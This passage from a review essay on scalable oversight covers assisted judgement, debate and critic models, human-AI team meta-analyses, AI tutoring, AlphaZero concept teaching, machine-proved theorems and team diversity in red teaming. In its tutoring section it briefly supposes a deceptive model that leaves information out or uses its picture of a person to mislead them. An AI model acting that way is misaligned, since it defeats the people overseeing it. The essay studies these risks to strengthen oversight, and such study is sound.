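Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported an influential earlier experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who simply chatted with a language model beat both the model alone and people alone on two sets of hard questions. One set came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and the other from QuALITY, which asks about long stories. The researchers thought participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

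In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined the transcripts. On the exam questions, people who reached the right answer had sent fewer messages on average (4.5) than those who did not (5.6), and people did best when they had not consulted the model at all. The researchers suggest that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they did not.

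That strategy can outscore both the person alone and the AI alone, even if the person never checks the AI's answers. Suppose an exam has 100 questions with four options each. A person knows 40 of the answers and guesses the other 60, scoring 40 + 15 = 55. The AI scores 65, and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and on the rest. A person who answers the 40 and copies the AI on the other 60 will score 40 + 39 = 79, but will catch none of the AI's 21 mistakes on those 60 questions. On a harder exam where the person knows none of the answers, the pair will score the same as the AI, and the person will again catch none of its mistakes.

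The transcripts do not prove that this happened. Hard questions could lead to longer conversations and more wrong answers, even if people were questioning the model carefully. The strategy also does not explain the gain on the story questions, where the length of the conversation made no difference. Participants had five minutes, too little to read the story, so they could seldom have known the answer already. The reanalysis is still a good reason not to treat a higher joint score as proof that people can spot a model's errors.

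Recchia and colleagues then gave people much more time to check. They recruited 106 freelancers and asked each of them 48 two-option questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

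The groups scored 73 per cent with the research questions and 74 per cent without, not a significant difference. GPT-4 scored 75 per cent, so participants would have done about as well by accepting all its answers as they did after around 16 hours of research each.

The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Several wrote that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Some of the added confidence may have been reasonable, since a thorough search that finds no objection is a reason to trust an answer more. But these searches were not thorough enough to justify a large increase. Experts judged that when the AI's answer was wrong, only 39 per cent of its research questions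 were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

### Critics and debate

Researchers have also tried to help judges by having an AI argue against an answer. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs, and it did better than individual people. But Jain and colleagues note that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic that finds more real problems also tends to report more false ones, and people could help by weeding those out.

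Debate has mixed results too. Jain and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and conclude that debate helps when the debaters know something the judge does not, such as the contents of a text the judge can't see, and gives little benefit otherwise. In their own experiment, people saw one AI output arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. This caused no over-reliance, but accuracy was 64.9 per cent, slightly below the 67.3 per cent achieved by people without help. The model had not been trained to argue both sides, and people may have ignored the arguments because there was so much to read.

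The result also depends on what researchers compare debate with. Many have compared it with a single AI adviser instructed to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real adviser usually argues for its own best answer, so a person who follows a good one will score well. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which human judges using debate or a similar method with a leading model had scored higher than people with that kind of adviser. In their small trial with GPT-3.5, people who chatted with the model scored 69 per cent, people who also saw arguments for both answers scored 73 per cent, and the model alone scored 75 per cent.

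### The wider record

The fact-checking gain looks less typical when compared with the rest of the research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the people alone or the AI alone by 0.23. On a test where scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, that shortfall would be 2.3 points.

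Much depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better. This fits Jain and colleagues' result, since their router had found a set of sentences that people judged better than the AI did. Combinations also tended to show losses on decisions, which include judging an AI's output, and gains on creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone did not show the overall shortfall, so it remained unclear whether newer AI had changed the result.

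The same three researchers have since returned to the question in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using generative AI agents to find and read the studies. The agents extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, but the pattern matches the one they had found by hand.

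In the newer review, 451 experiments compared people with and without AI, but only 54 tested the AI alone. Most research on working with generative AI therefore cannot show whether the person added anything. Crowdworkers also gained less from AI than other participants did. Jain, Xu, Shi and their colleagues all recruited through Prolific, a crowdwork platform, so specialists might gain more from the same help.

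Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work between them. Dividing the work may have helped, or researchers may mostly divide tasks that split easily, unlike the deception transcripts, where splitting the task lost the original question. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning the same tasks to be divided or left whole.

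## Can AI systems teach people what they have learned?

Chess and Go players seem to have learned from programs that beat them, although the most direct experiment was very small. In mathematics, AI systems now prove theorems faster than people can work out what the proofs mean.

The experiments on assisted judgement showed that people who receive an AI's answers often repeat its mistakes. A person who learned what the AI has learned could judge new cases without its help. Researchers first have to extract that knowledge in a form people can learn, and then test whether anyone has learned it.

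### A model as a tutor

Most interpretability research treats a model as a specimen to examine. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want it to be a teacher as well. Their approach has three components:

- **Proactive assistance:** the model volunteers clarifications and suggests what to explore, without waiting for the right question.
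- **Multi-turn interaction:** the user's understanding builds up over a long conversation, in which either side can go back and try again.
- **Mutual mental model:** the model keeps track of what the user knows and has misunderstood, while the user forms a mental model of the AI.

Suppose a developer wants to know what a model counts as a good answer, and assumes that accuracy is the only criterion. A tutor that detected this assumption could tell her that the model also favours flowery language, then quiz her on pairs of answers until she could predict which one the model would choose. Kim and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can manage alone, so the tutor needs to work out what its pupil can already do. They also suggest inventing new words for a model's concepts, since what a model treats as "good" may differ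 a little from what a person means by the word.

Kim and colleagues ran no experiments to test these proposals. They admit that their approach depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive model could deliberately leave information out, and conversation is an inefficient way to check for omissions. For high-stakes work, such as looking for hidden aims, they recommend methods that inspect the model directly. The model's information about the person it is teaching adds to the danger, because a model that can predict what someone will find convincing can mislead them more easily.

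As a partial remedy, they propose "open-model surgery", in which researchers switch off or amplify parts of a model while asking it to explain what has changed. They compare this to neurosurgeons talking to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with the evidence from its internals. But researchers could catch a lie only if they already had some independent idea of what the altered part did.

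An honest model could still teach something false. Kim and colleagues concede that models have little insight into why they behave as they do, much as native speakers can speak fluently but not state the rules of grammar. They hope that a person can help a model work out why it behaves as it does by posing hypothetical cases. Developers would still have to compare the model's explanations with its behavior.

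That comparison is also the simplest way to test the lesson, and it is the same prediction test that researchers apply to written explanations. If the aim was instead to improve the model, researchers can check whether the learner now gets better results from it. If nobody can look up the true answer, they can use a practical measure, such as whether a chess player's rating goes up.

It is harder to find out what made a lesson work. When researchers test a written explanation, everyone in the group reads the same text. In a conversation with a model, the learner's replies affect what the model says next, so two people who start with the same question may receive different lessons. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Researchers could still randomly assign people to the tutor or a written explanation and compare average results, but a difference would not show which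 part of the conversation mattered, and it might not hold for people with other backgrounds. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners during development, although a model's good score would again be weak evidence about people.

### Finding AlphaZero's concepts

The closest thing to a demonstration comes from chess, where researchers extracted ideas from a program that did not explain them. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that strong players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published their work in 2025.

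They began with difficult positions, those on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. To choose a move, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that when it preferred one continuation to another, some concept lay behind the preference, and that the concept corresponded to a direction in the network's activations. They therefore looked for a list of numbers, *v*, that scored the chosen continuation at least as high as the rejected one at every step:

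*v · activations(chosen line, step t) ≥ v · activations(rejected line, step t), for every t*

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Many lists could meet these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero and keeps the concept simple. A list of all zeros would also meet them, so some further condition must exclude it. For a concept that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

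The method worked on concepts people already had names for. The conditions held on new positions 99 per cent of the time for concepts such as the presence of a particular piece, and 92 per cent of the time for a set of strategic themes. When the researchers strengthened the direction for a strategic concept inside the network, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme, so the direction affects how the program plays.

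Most of the candidate concepts were of no use for teaching. Some applied to only one position, and others were already familiar. To remove the first kind, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in the relevant positions. They trained this version on examples of the concept, then tested it on new ones. It improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the examples taught something specific. At this stage 97.6 per cent of the candidates failed, mostly or entirely because the researchers could not find an earlier version that played the relevant positions badly enough.

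To test whether a concept was new to people, they took 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's, and recorded the network's activations for each. They broke each collection down into basic patterns and tried to rebuild the concept by adding patterns together:

*novelty = error when rebuilding v from human games − error when rebuilding v from AlphaZero's games*

If the error is 0.30 with patterns from human games and 0.22 with patterns from AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.08. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score stayed positive however many patterns they used. This filter removed another 27.1 per cent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

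The novelty score measures novelty only indirectly. Both sets of positions went through AlphaZero's network, so the score compares how the program represents the two kinds of game. It doesn't measure what the players knew, and a grandmaster may know an idea well but rarely get the chance to use it.

### What four grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, which correspond to tests of 12 puzzles for three players and 16 for the fourth.

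| Grandmaster | Before | After | Additional puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one position, one grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then withdrew it to the grandmaster's square. The grandmaster, who called this idea "clever" on seeing it, had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first and later solved two of four new ones.

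Another concept involved giving up a pawn for space and active pieces. The grandmaster who studied it did not learn it, finding AlphaZero's move in one of the early puzzles but missing its move in a later one. Schut and colleagues suspect that players' rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, make some plans hard for them to consider.

The 11 extra puzzles the players solved are suggestive evidence at most. If the training had no effect and each player was as likely to get worse as better, all four would still improve one time in 16. The lack of a control group is a larger problem. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may have got used to the format. They may also have noticed that the answer was usually a move they would normally reject, which would raise their scores even if they hadn't learned any particular concept.

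When the researchers taught the concepts to a neural network, they dealt with this last problem by training a second network on random positions. They could have done the same with people. Suppose that another group of grandmasters had studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions and improved from 25 to 40 per cent. Then only about 6 of the 21 points that the four actual participants gained would be due to the concepts.

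The scores may also be too low. Grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else, which counted as a failure. On balance, the study makes it plausible that very strong players can learn something from such examples. It does not give a usable estimate of how much, and it provides little evidence about weaker players, who might not see the pattern in four positions. It also does not show that anyone could state the concepts. Even the researchers could describe them only by relating them to familiar ideas such as space and recapture.

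### Go after AlphaGo

There is a larger body of evidence outside experiments. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in one game completely surprised Lee and the commentators, and Schut and colleagues note that players still discuss the move as an example of knowledge that only a machine had.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. Human moves improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves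 became associated with better play.

The size of the record and the timing of the improvement make it hard to attribute to luck. But there is no comparison group of professionals who never saw the programs, and a Go program judged the play. A player could score well by memorising the openings that program rates highly, without knowing why they are good. Improvement late in a game, in positions that no one could have prepared for, would be better evidence of understanding than improvement in the opening.

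Even so, this may be the most encouraging case so far. Professionals could play through the programs' games, try the ideas against strong opponents and keep what worked, without anyone having to find a concept vector. Chess players similarly noticed, by studying its games themselves, that AlphaZero often advanced the pawns at the edges of the board. Learners get quick, clear results in both games, but someone trying to understand why a language model gave dangerous advice does not.

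### Proofs that are correct but not yet understood

In mathematics, AI systems have recently produced knowledge that is certainly correct but that almost nobody can explain. In November 2026, Michael Douglas, David Gross and three other physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well defined (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). The proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. The physicists checked that the roughly one million lines of code addressed the right problem, as described in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof also has a 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical language, which the physicists said they "do not claim to fully understand".

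The proof builds on techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would probably have finished the job by the 1990s. A specialist who wants to understand the proof can therefore start with Balaban's work.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, is harder for people to learn from. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code. He had chosen the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, Alpöge admitted that he was not yet expert in those parts and that his summary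 of them "might make zero sense".

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, told the Hindustan Times that "we just don't know what the proof is" (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). Claude wrote a description in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day, and Alpöge chose not to publish it.

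Understanding why this theorem is true matters a great deal, because hardly anyone had doubted it and mathematicians had already built a large body of work on the assumption that it was right. "We really wanted to know why it was true," James Maynard of Oxford said, and Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians had hoped for ideas they could use elsewhere. William Thurston argued in 1994 that success in mathematics should be measured by whether people come to understand and think more clearly. By that measure, Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, was unimpressed. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as saying, "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did."

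These reactions came within days of the announcement, so they describe a starting point. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge and wrote that "Now the work on RH can begin". How far that work can go depends on why the proof is hard to follow. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises, in Japanese, an interview with Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto recorded before the proof appeared. Litt said that a proof may be hard to follow because it is badly explained, or because it is so complicated that nobody could read it in a lifetime. Better teaching would solve the first problem, but the second would require a shorter proof. Alpöge expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary, so a shorter proof may be possible.

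Experience with slightly older AI proofs suggests that bad explanation is a large part of the problem. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen describes his first reading of an OpenAI model's proof that extended his theorem. He was glad that the proof began where his paper had stopped and got past the limits of his method, using techniques that specialists in neighbouring fields probably collectively knew. However, he found the model's account of its reasoning "interesting but opaque". The account stated the problem, made a leap of intuition to the key construction, and showed by calculation that the construction worked, but it didn't explain the leap, which is the part a student would most want explained.

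Others have found ideas they recognise. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis, with a 199-page paper written by AI. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times that it used many things "that people had toyed with" but never managed to put together. A survey of OpenAI's October results, *What the Machine Invented* (2026), tries to identify the central device in each proof and decide whether it is new. It traces one construction, which makes a fluid carry out any computation, to three existing ideas. It judges a device in another proof, about how many electrons an atom can hold, to be new. The device is to suppose that someone has made a blurred observation of where the electrons are, and to calculate how much energy this takes. The amount does not depend on the number of particles, so mathematicians could use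 this sort of result on other problems.

An extracted idea is easier to learn than a million lines of code, and researchers could test whether people have learned it. They could give mathematicians who had studied a proof a related problem that the proof does not cover, and see whether they solved it more often than equally able colleagues who knew only that the theorem was true. If they did, they would have learned something from the machine beyond the fact that the theorem was true.

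Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI has asked outside experts to write their own explanations of some of its results. AI may also help explain them. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post otherwise hostile to OpenAI, says that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups had AI agents turning it into readable documents. The physicist Adam Brown, who works at Google DeepMind, hopes that AI will become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs. Language models have already taught him things he did not know in his own field.

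However, a readable explanation may not match the proof that the software checked. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, as both a paper and a Lean proof. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues later showed that the two did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who studied the paper to learn why the verified proof works would have been studying a different argument.

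Mathematicians could find the mismatch because they could compare the paper with the code. They can also ask an AI tutor to translate each step of its explanation into Lean and see whether Lean accepts it. A developer has no such checker for a model's explanation of why it prefers one answer to another. She can test the explanation on new cases, or change the model's internals and see whether it behaves as the explanation implies.

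## Do diverse and multidisciplinary teams understand AI systems better?

There is little direct evidence that teams with several kinds of expertise notice things about an AI system that teams of similar people would miss, though there are good reasons to expect them to. Outside AI, diverse teams perform only slightly better on average. In one large experiment with AI engineers, combining the work of people whose errors differed improved the results, but those people never worked together.

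### Three kinds of diversity

Members of a team can differ in discipline (their training and methods), in demographic background (such as sex, age or ethnicity), and in how they think (how they picture a problem and what they try when they get stuck). These differences often overlap, but people who differ in one way may be alike in another. For example, two engineers from different continents may have learned the same methods.

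People often cite evidence about one kind of diversity to support claims about another. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that this leads researchers to unjustified conclusions. For example, the best-known theorem about diversity concerns differences in how people think. The University of Michigan's press release for it, *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, cautioned that "diversity" did not necessarily mean differences in race, gender, age or life experience.

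### How different errors cancel out

Suppose two people estimate how many of 100 test conversations a chatbot will mishandle. The true number is 10, and they guess 8 and 14. Their average is 11, which is off by 1, so the group's squared error is 1. Their own squared errors are 4 and 16, an average of 10. Each guess is 3 away from the group's average of 11, so the spread of the guesses, measured as the average squared distance, is 9. These three numbers always fit together in the same way:

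*group's squared error = members' average squared error − spread of their estimates*

*1 = 10 − 9*

The rule holds because each person's error is the difference between their guess and the group's average plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring the errors and averaging them gives the average square of the first difference, the square of the second, and a cross term, which is zero because the guesses above the average balance those below it.

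A spread of guesses helps when people err in different directions. If the guesses had been 12 and 14, each person would have been as far from the true value of 10 as before, but the average would have been 13 and the group's squared error 9. The group also does not always beat its best member. If the guesses had been 10 and 14, the first person would have done better alone.

More disagreement can make a group less accurate, although the formula is easily misread as advice to increase it. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the spread and the average error depend on the same guesses, so changing one usually changes the other. If the second person had guessed 20 instead of 14, the spread would have risen from 9 to 36, but the members' average squared error would have risen from 10 to 52, and the group's from 1 to 16. A psychologist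 who joins a team of engineers improves its estimates if she is reasonably accurate and makes different mistakes from theirs. The formula applies only to numbers that a team can average, which excludes most explanations of why a model behaves as it does.

### Does diversity trump ability?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled teams that search for a solution together. Each problem solver is a rule that takes one possible solution and returns another that is at least as good. Team members take turns, each starting from where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result.

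Romaniega gives a small example with four possible solutions and three solvers:

| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to | Solver 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | B | A | B |
| B | 0.50 | B | C | B |
| C | 0.75 | D | C | C |
| D | 1.00 | D | D | D |

Solver 1 is the best individual, with an average result of 0.75 against about 0.69 for each of the others. But when it starts from A, it gets stuck at B, and so would any number of copies of it. Solver 2 can move from B to C, and solver 1 can then reach D. Together, the two always reach D, even though solver 2 is weaker on its own.

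Hong and Page's theorem gives conditions under which a large enough group of problem solvers drawn at random will beat an equally large group made up of the best individuals from an even larger draw. It assumes that every solver sometimes fails, that every solution short of the best can be improved by some solver, that one solver is better on average than the rest, and that there is an unlimited supply of copies of each solver. Page later called this result "diversity trumps ability" and wrote that it was true just as 1 + 1 = 2 is true.

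In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. To show this, she imagined six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six, and the theorem's assumptions guarantee that all six together always succeed. In 10,000 rolls, the best solver will come up more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" will be fifty copies of it, which do no better than one. The random group does better because it includes all six solvers. Employers can't hire fifty copies of one applicant, so the result has no bearing on whom to hire.

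Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten random solvers beat the ten best from a pool of 6,840. Thompson reproduced this result, but when she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve searches. She added that the measure only counted how often two solvers differed, so Hong and Page could as easily have called it "hostility" and recommended teams whose members dislike each other.

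Abigail Thompson's critics have defended Hong and Page's theorem more successfully than its application to real teams. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls her objections "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to whether the theorem is valid, though it finds considerable value in her discussion of randomness. Daniel Singer answered her point about randomness in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). But he also worked with Grim and colleagues on *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, which urges caution because the result changed with how random the simulated problem was. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which reports a replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot reliably show when.

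Tests on people have also given mixed results. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* describes two experiments that Krause and colleagues ran with the same participants. Diversity beat ability when the participants guessed the number of marbles in a jar, but not when they worked on an abstract statistical problem.

Romaniega proved an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", which shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. In his version, one member of the diverse group makes a bad move from one particular solution, and the search stops if two members keep undoing each other's work. The able group then always finds the best solution, while the diverse group sometimes fails. Neither theorem is enough to decide which kind of team to hire. Romaniega more usefully reads the original theorem as showing that a group gains from somebody who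 can make progress where the others are stuck.

A real team must also recognise that progress. Teams in Hong and Page's model always do, because every solver ranks the solutions in the same way. But when people investigate AI, an engineer might dismiss a lawyer's remark that explains a model's behaviour, just as the AI investigator in AuditBench missed the meaning of some clues.

### What research on teams has found

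Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, after searching in 13 languages. They registered their plan in advance and decided that they would treat a correlation below 0.1 as too small to matter much. All of their average correlations were well below that:

| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Correlation with performance | 95% confidence interval |
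|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 0.014 | 0.001 to 0.026 |
| Cognitive | Level of education, degree | 0.020 | 0.001 to 0.039 |
| Job-related | Length of service, job function | 0.042 | 0.025 to 0.058 |
| All kinds | | 0.024 | 0.015 to 0.033 |

A correlation of 0.042 means that if someone ranked many teams by job-related diversity, a team in the more diverse half would have about a 51 per cent chance of also being in the better-performing half. (This assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.)

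Differences in discipline appear in two rows of the table because Wallrich and colleagues count a person's degree as cognitive diversity and their job function as job-related diversity. Both types of diversity had small positive correlations with performance. Few of the results came from measuring how people think, since the "cognitive" row is mostly about education. The evidence on personality and intelligence was inconclusive.

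Research and development teams most resemble the teams that study AI systems. The correlation for them was 0.058, compared with 0.020 for other teams, which raises the 51 per cent to about 52. Wallrich and colleagues found slightly stronger links for complex and creative tasks. They think the benefits of wider knowledge and the harm from friction between groups roughly cancel out on average.

The correlation varies widely around these averages. The researchers expect it to fall between −0.17 and 0.22 in 80 per cent of settings, so diversity may help or harm particular teams a good deal. The link was stronger in countries where people defer less to authority, and Wallrich and colleagues infer that teams benefit more from differing views when no one person holds all the authority. This fits the problem of the engineer and the lawyer, since a team has to listen to a specialist to benefit from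 their insight.

These are correlations, so they do not show that diversity caused the difference. Nearly half the results came from management teams, whose success depends on much besides who is on them. The figure for demographic diversity may also be too high, because significant negative results were published only about a third as often as the researchers' statistical model predicted.

### Four hundred engineers

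The most direct evidence on AI comes from *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), in which about 400 machine-learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's scores on a mathematics test from biographical details of the kind found in a job application. The programs then made about 8.2 million predictions in total for 20,000 new people whose true scores the researchers knew. The researchers also gave each program pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender, to see whether it treated them differently.

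The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received training data that misrepresented the population, as real data often do, and the second received representative data. The third received the same data as the first, with a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received that data and reminder, plus a plain guide to correcting the problem.

Biased predictions came mostly from biased data, though the paper's summary does not give a percentage. About a third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers who had it working harder. The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less variable rather than by reducing bias. The guide helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it and wrote worse programs than engineers who had only the reminder.

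Female engineers and those from ethnic minorities did not write less biased programs than other engineers. This is evidence, at least for this task, against the common idea that members of disadvantaged groups notice bias that their colleagues overlook. But engineers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, especially among men, so averaging the predictions of a man and a woman improved accuracy more than averaging those of two men, even though the women were no more accurate individually.

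The error formula explains how both results can be true. A mixed pair can beat a uniform one, even if its members are no better individually, as long as they make different mistakes. But averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone makes. If all the engineers learn from data that underrate women, a team drawn from every background may underrate them too.

Cowgill and colleagues formed these pairs on a computer after the engineers had finished, so the pairs never had to explain anything to each other or settle a disagreement. About 80 per cent of the engineers attended the same kind of university bootcamp, so the experiment provides little evidence about mixing disciplines. It also measured how well the engineers built a system, which may not reflect how well they would understand one that someone else built.

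### When AI reviewers make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use AI systems to review other AI systems, and a panel of reviewers is worth less than it appears if they tend to miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula from survey sampling to calculate how much less. If *n* equally good reviewers make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, then:

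*effective number of reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)*

In one study, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. By the formula for correlated votes, this implies a correlation of about 0.44 between judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes. Using models from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee varied judgments.

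Ghanem and Al-Bander also describe what happens when reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose a weakness common to one family of models makes them all miss the same 20 per cent of faults, and each model independently misses 30 per cent of the rest. One reviewer will miss 44 per cent of the faults. Five reviewers together will miss just over 20 per cent, and adding more from the same family cannot bring that below 20 per cent.

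A person may find the same cases hard as an AI does, even though they don't run on the same model. Knight and Leveson found that 27 programs written independently to the same specification failed together far more often than expected by chance. Shi and colleagues found correlations of 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between models and people. If all are equally accurate, the formula makes two models equivalent to 1.25 independent reviewers, and a model and a group of people equivalent to 1.42. The advantage of including people is modest, and it shrinks if they see the AI's answer first and copy its mistakes.

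### Who should be on a red team?

People most often call for diverse teams in red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) calls diverse participation essential because a system's weaknesses can affect groups of people differently. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) reports a public exercise meant to address complaints about companies' own red teams, including that their members are too similar and that they rely on their employers' categories of harm.

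*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 people who had experienced prejudice for attending universities outside Seoul. In South Korea, many people assume that graduates of these universities are less able, and regard this as a fair judgement of merit. The participants drew on their experience of discrimination to provoke biased answers from language models. The work caused some of them stress and negative thoughts about their group, but also gave them a greater sense of agency.

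Everyone in the study belonged to the stereotyped group, so the results cannot show whether outsiders would have found fewer failures. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which people rated the same conversation as more harmful if it targeted their own group. This suggests that who is on a red team affects what the team counts as a failure, which matters when outsiders may not notice an insult. It does not show that members of the group are better at provoking failures. Kim and colleagues also cite a case in which medical professionals found serious clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked, which is closer to evidence for mixing disciplines.

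The evidence that the choice of attacker matters is clearer when the attackers are AI systems. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), seven language models each wrote 1,000 attacks, which the researchers used to rank four chatbots on fairness towards women. The ranking depended on which model had written the attacks. A company that used only one attacker could therefore choose the wrong chatbot without realizing it.

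Adding people to a team may not help if they all work from the same list of harms. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) notes that automated attackers now beat human red teams on several benchmarks, but that each benchmark fixes in advance which harms and situations count. It distinguishes diversity from the "threat-model coverage gap", the difference between the people a test was written for and the people who will use the system. It compares this gap to medical trials that excluded women. A team's diversity doesn't determine whether its list is good, though a varied team may be more likely to question the list.

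None of these studies compared a multidisciplinary team with a single-discipline team of the same size and skill on the same AI system. Researchers could run this comparison by planting several faults in a model, then giving teams of engineers, teams of clinicians and mixed teams the same time and tools to find them. Judges would count the distinct faults in each report without knowing which team wrote it. Teams would need to be the same size because a larger group covers more ground whatever its members' backgrounds, as happened with Park and colleagues' student auditors.

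### Specialists who only rule out answers

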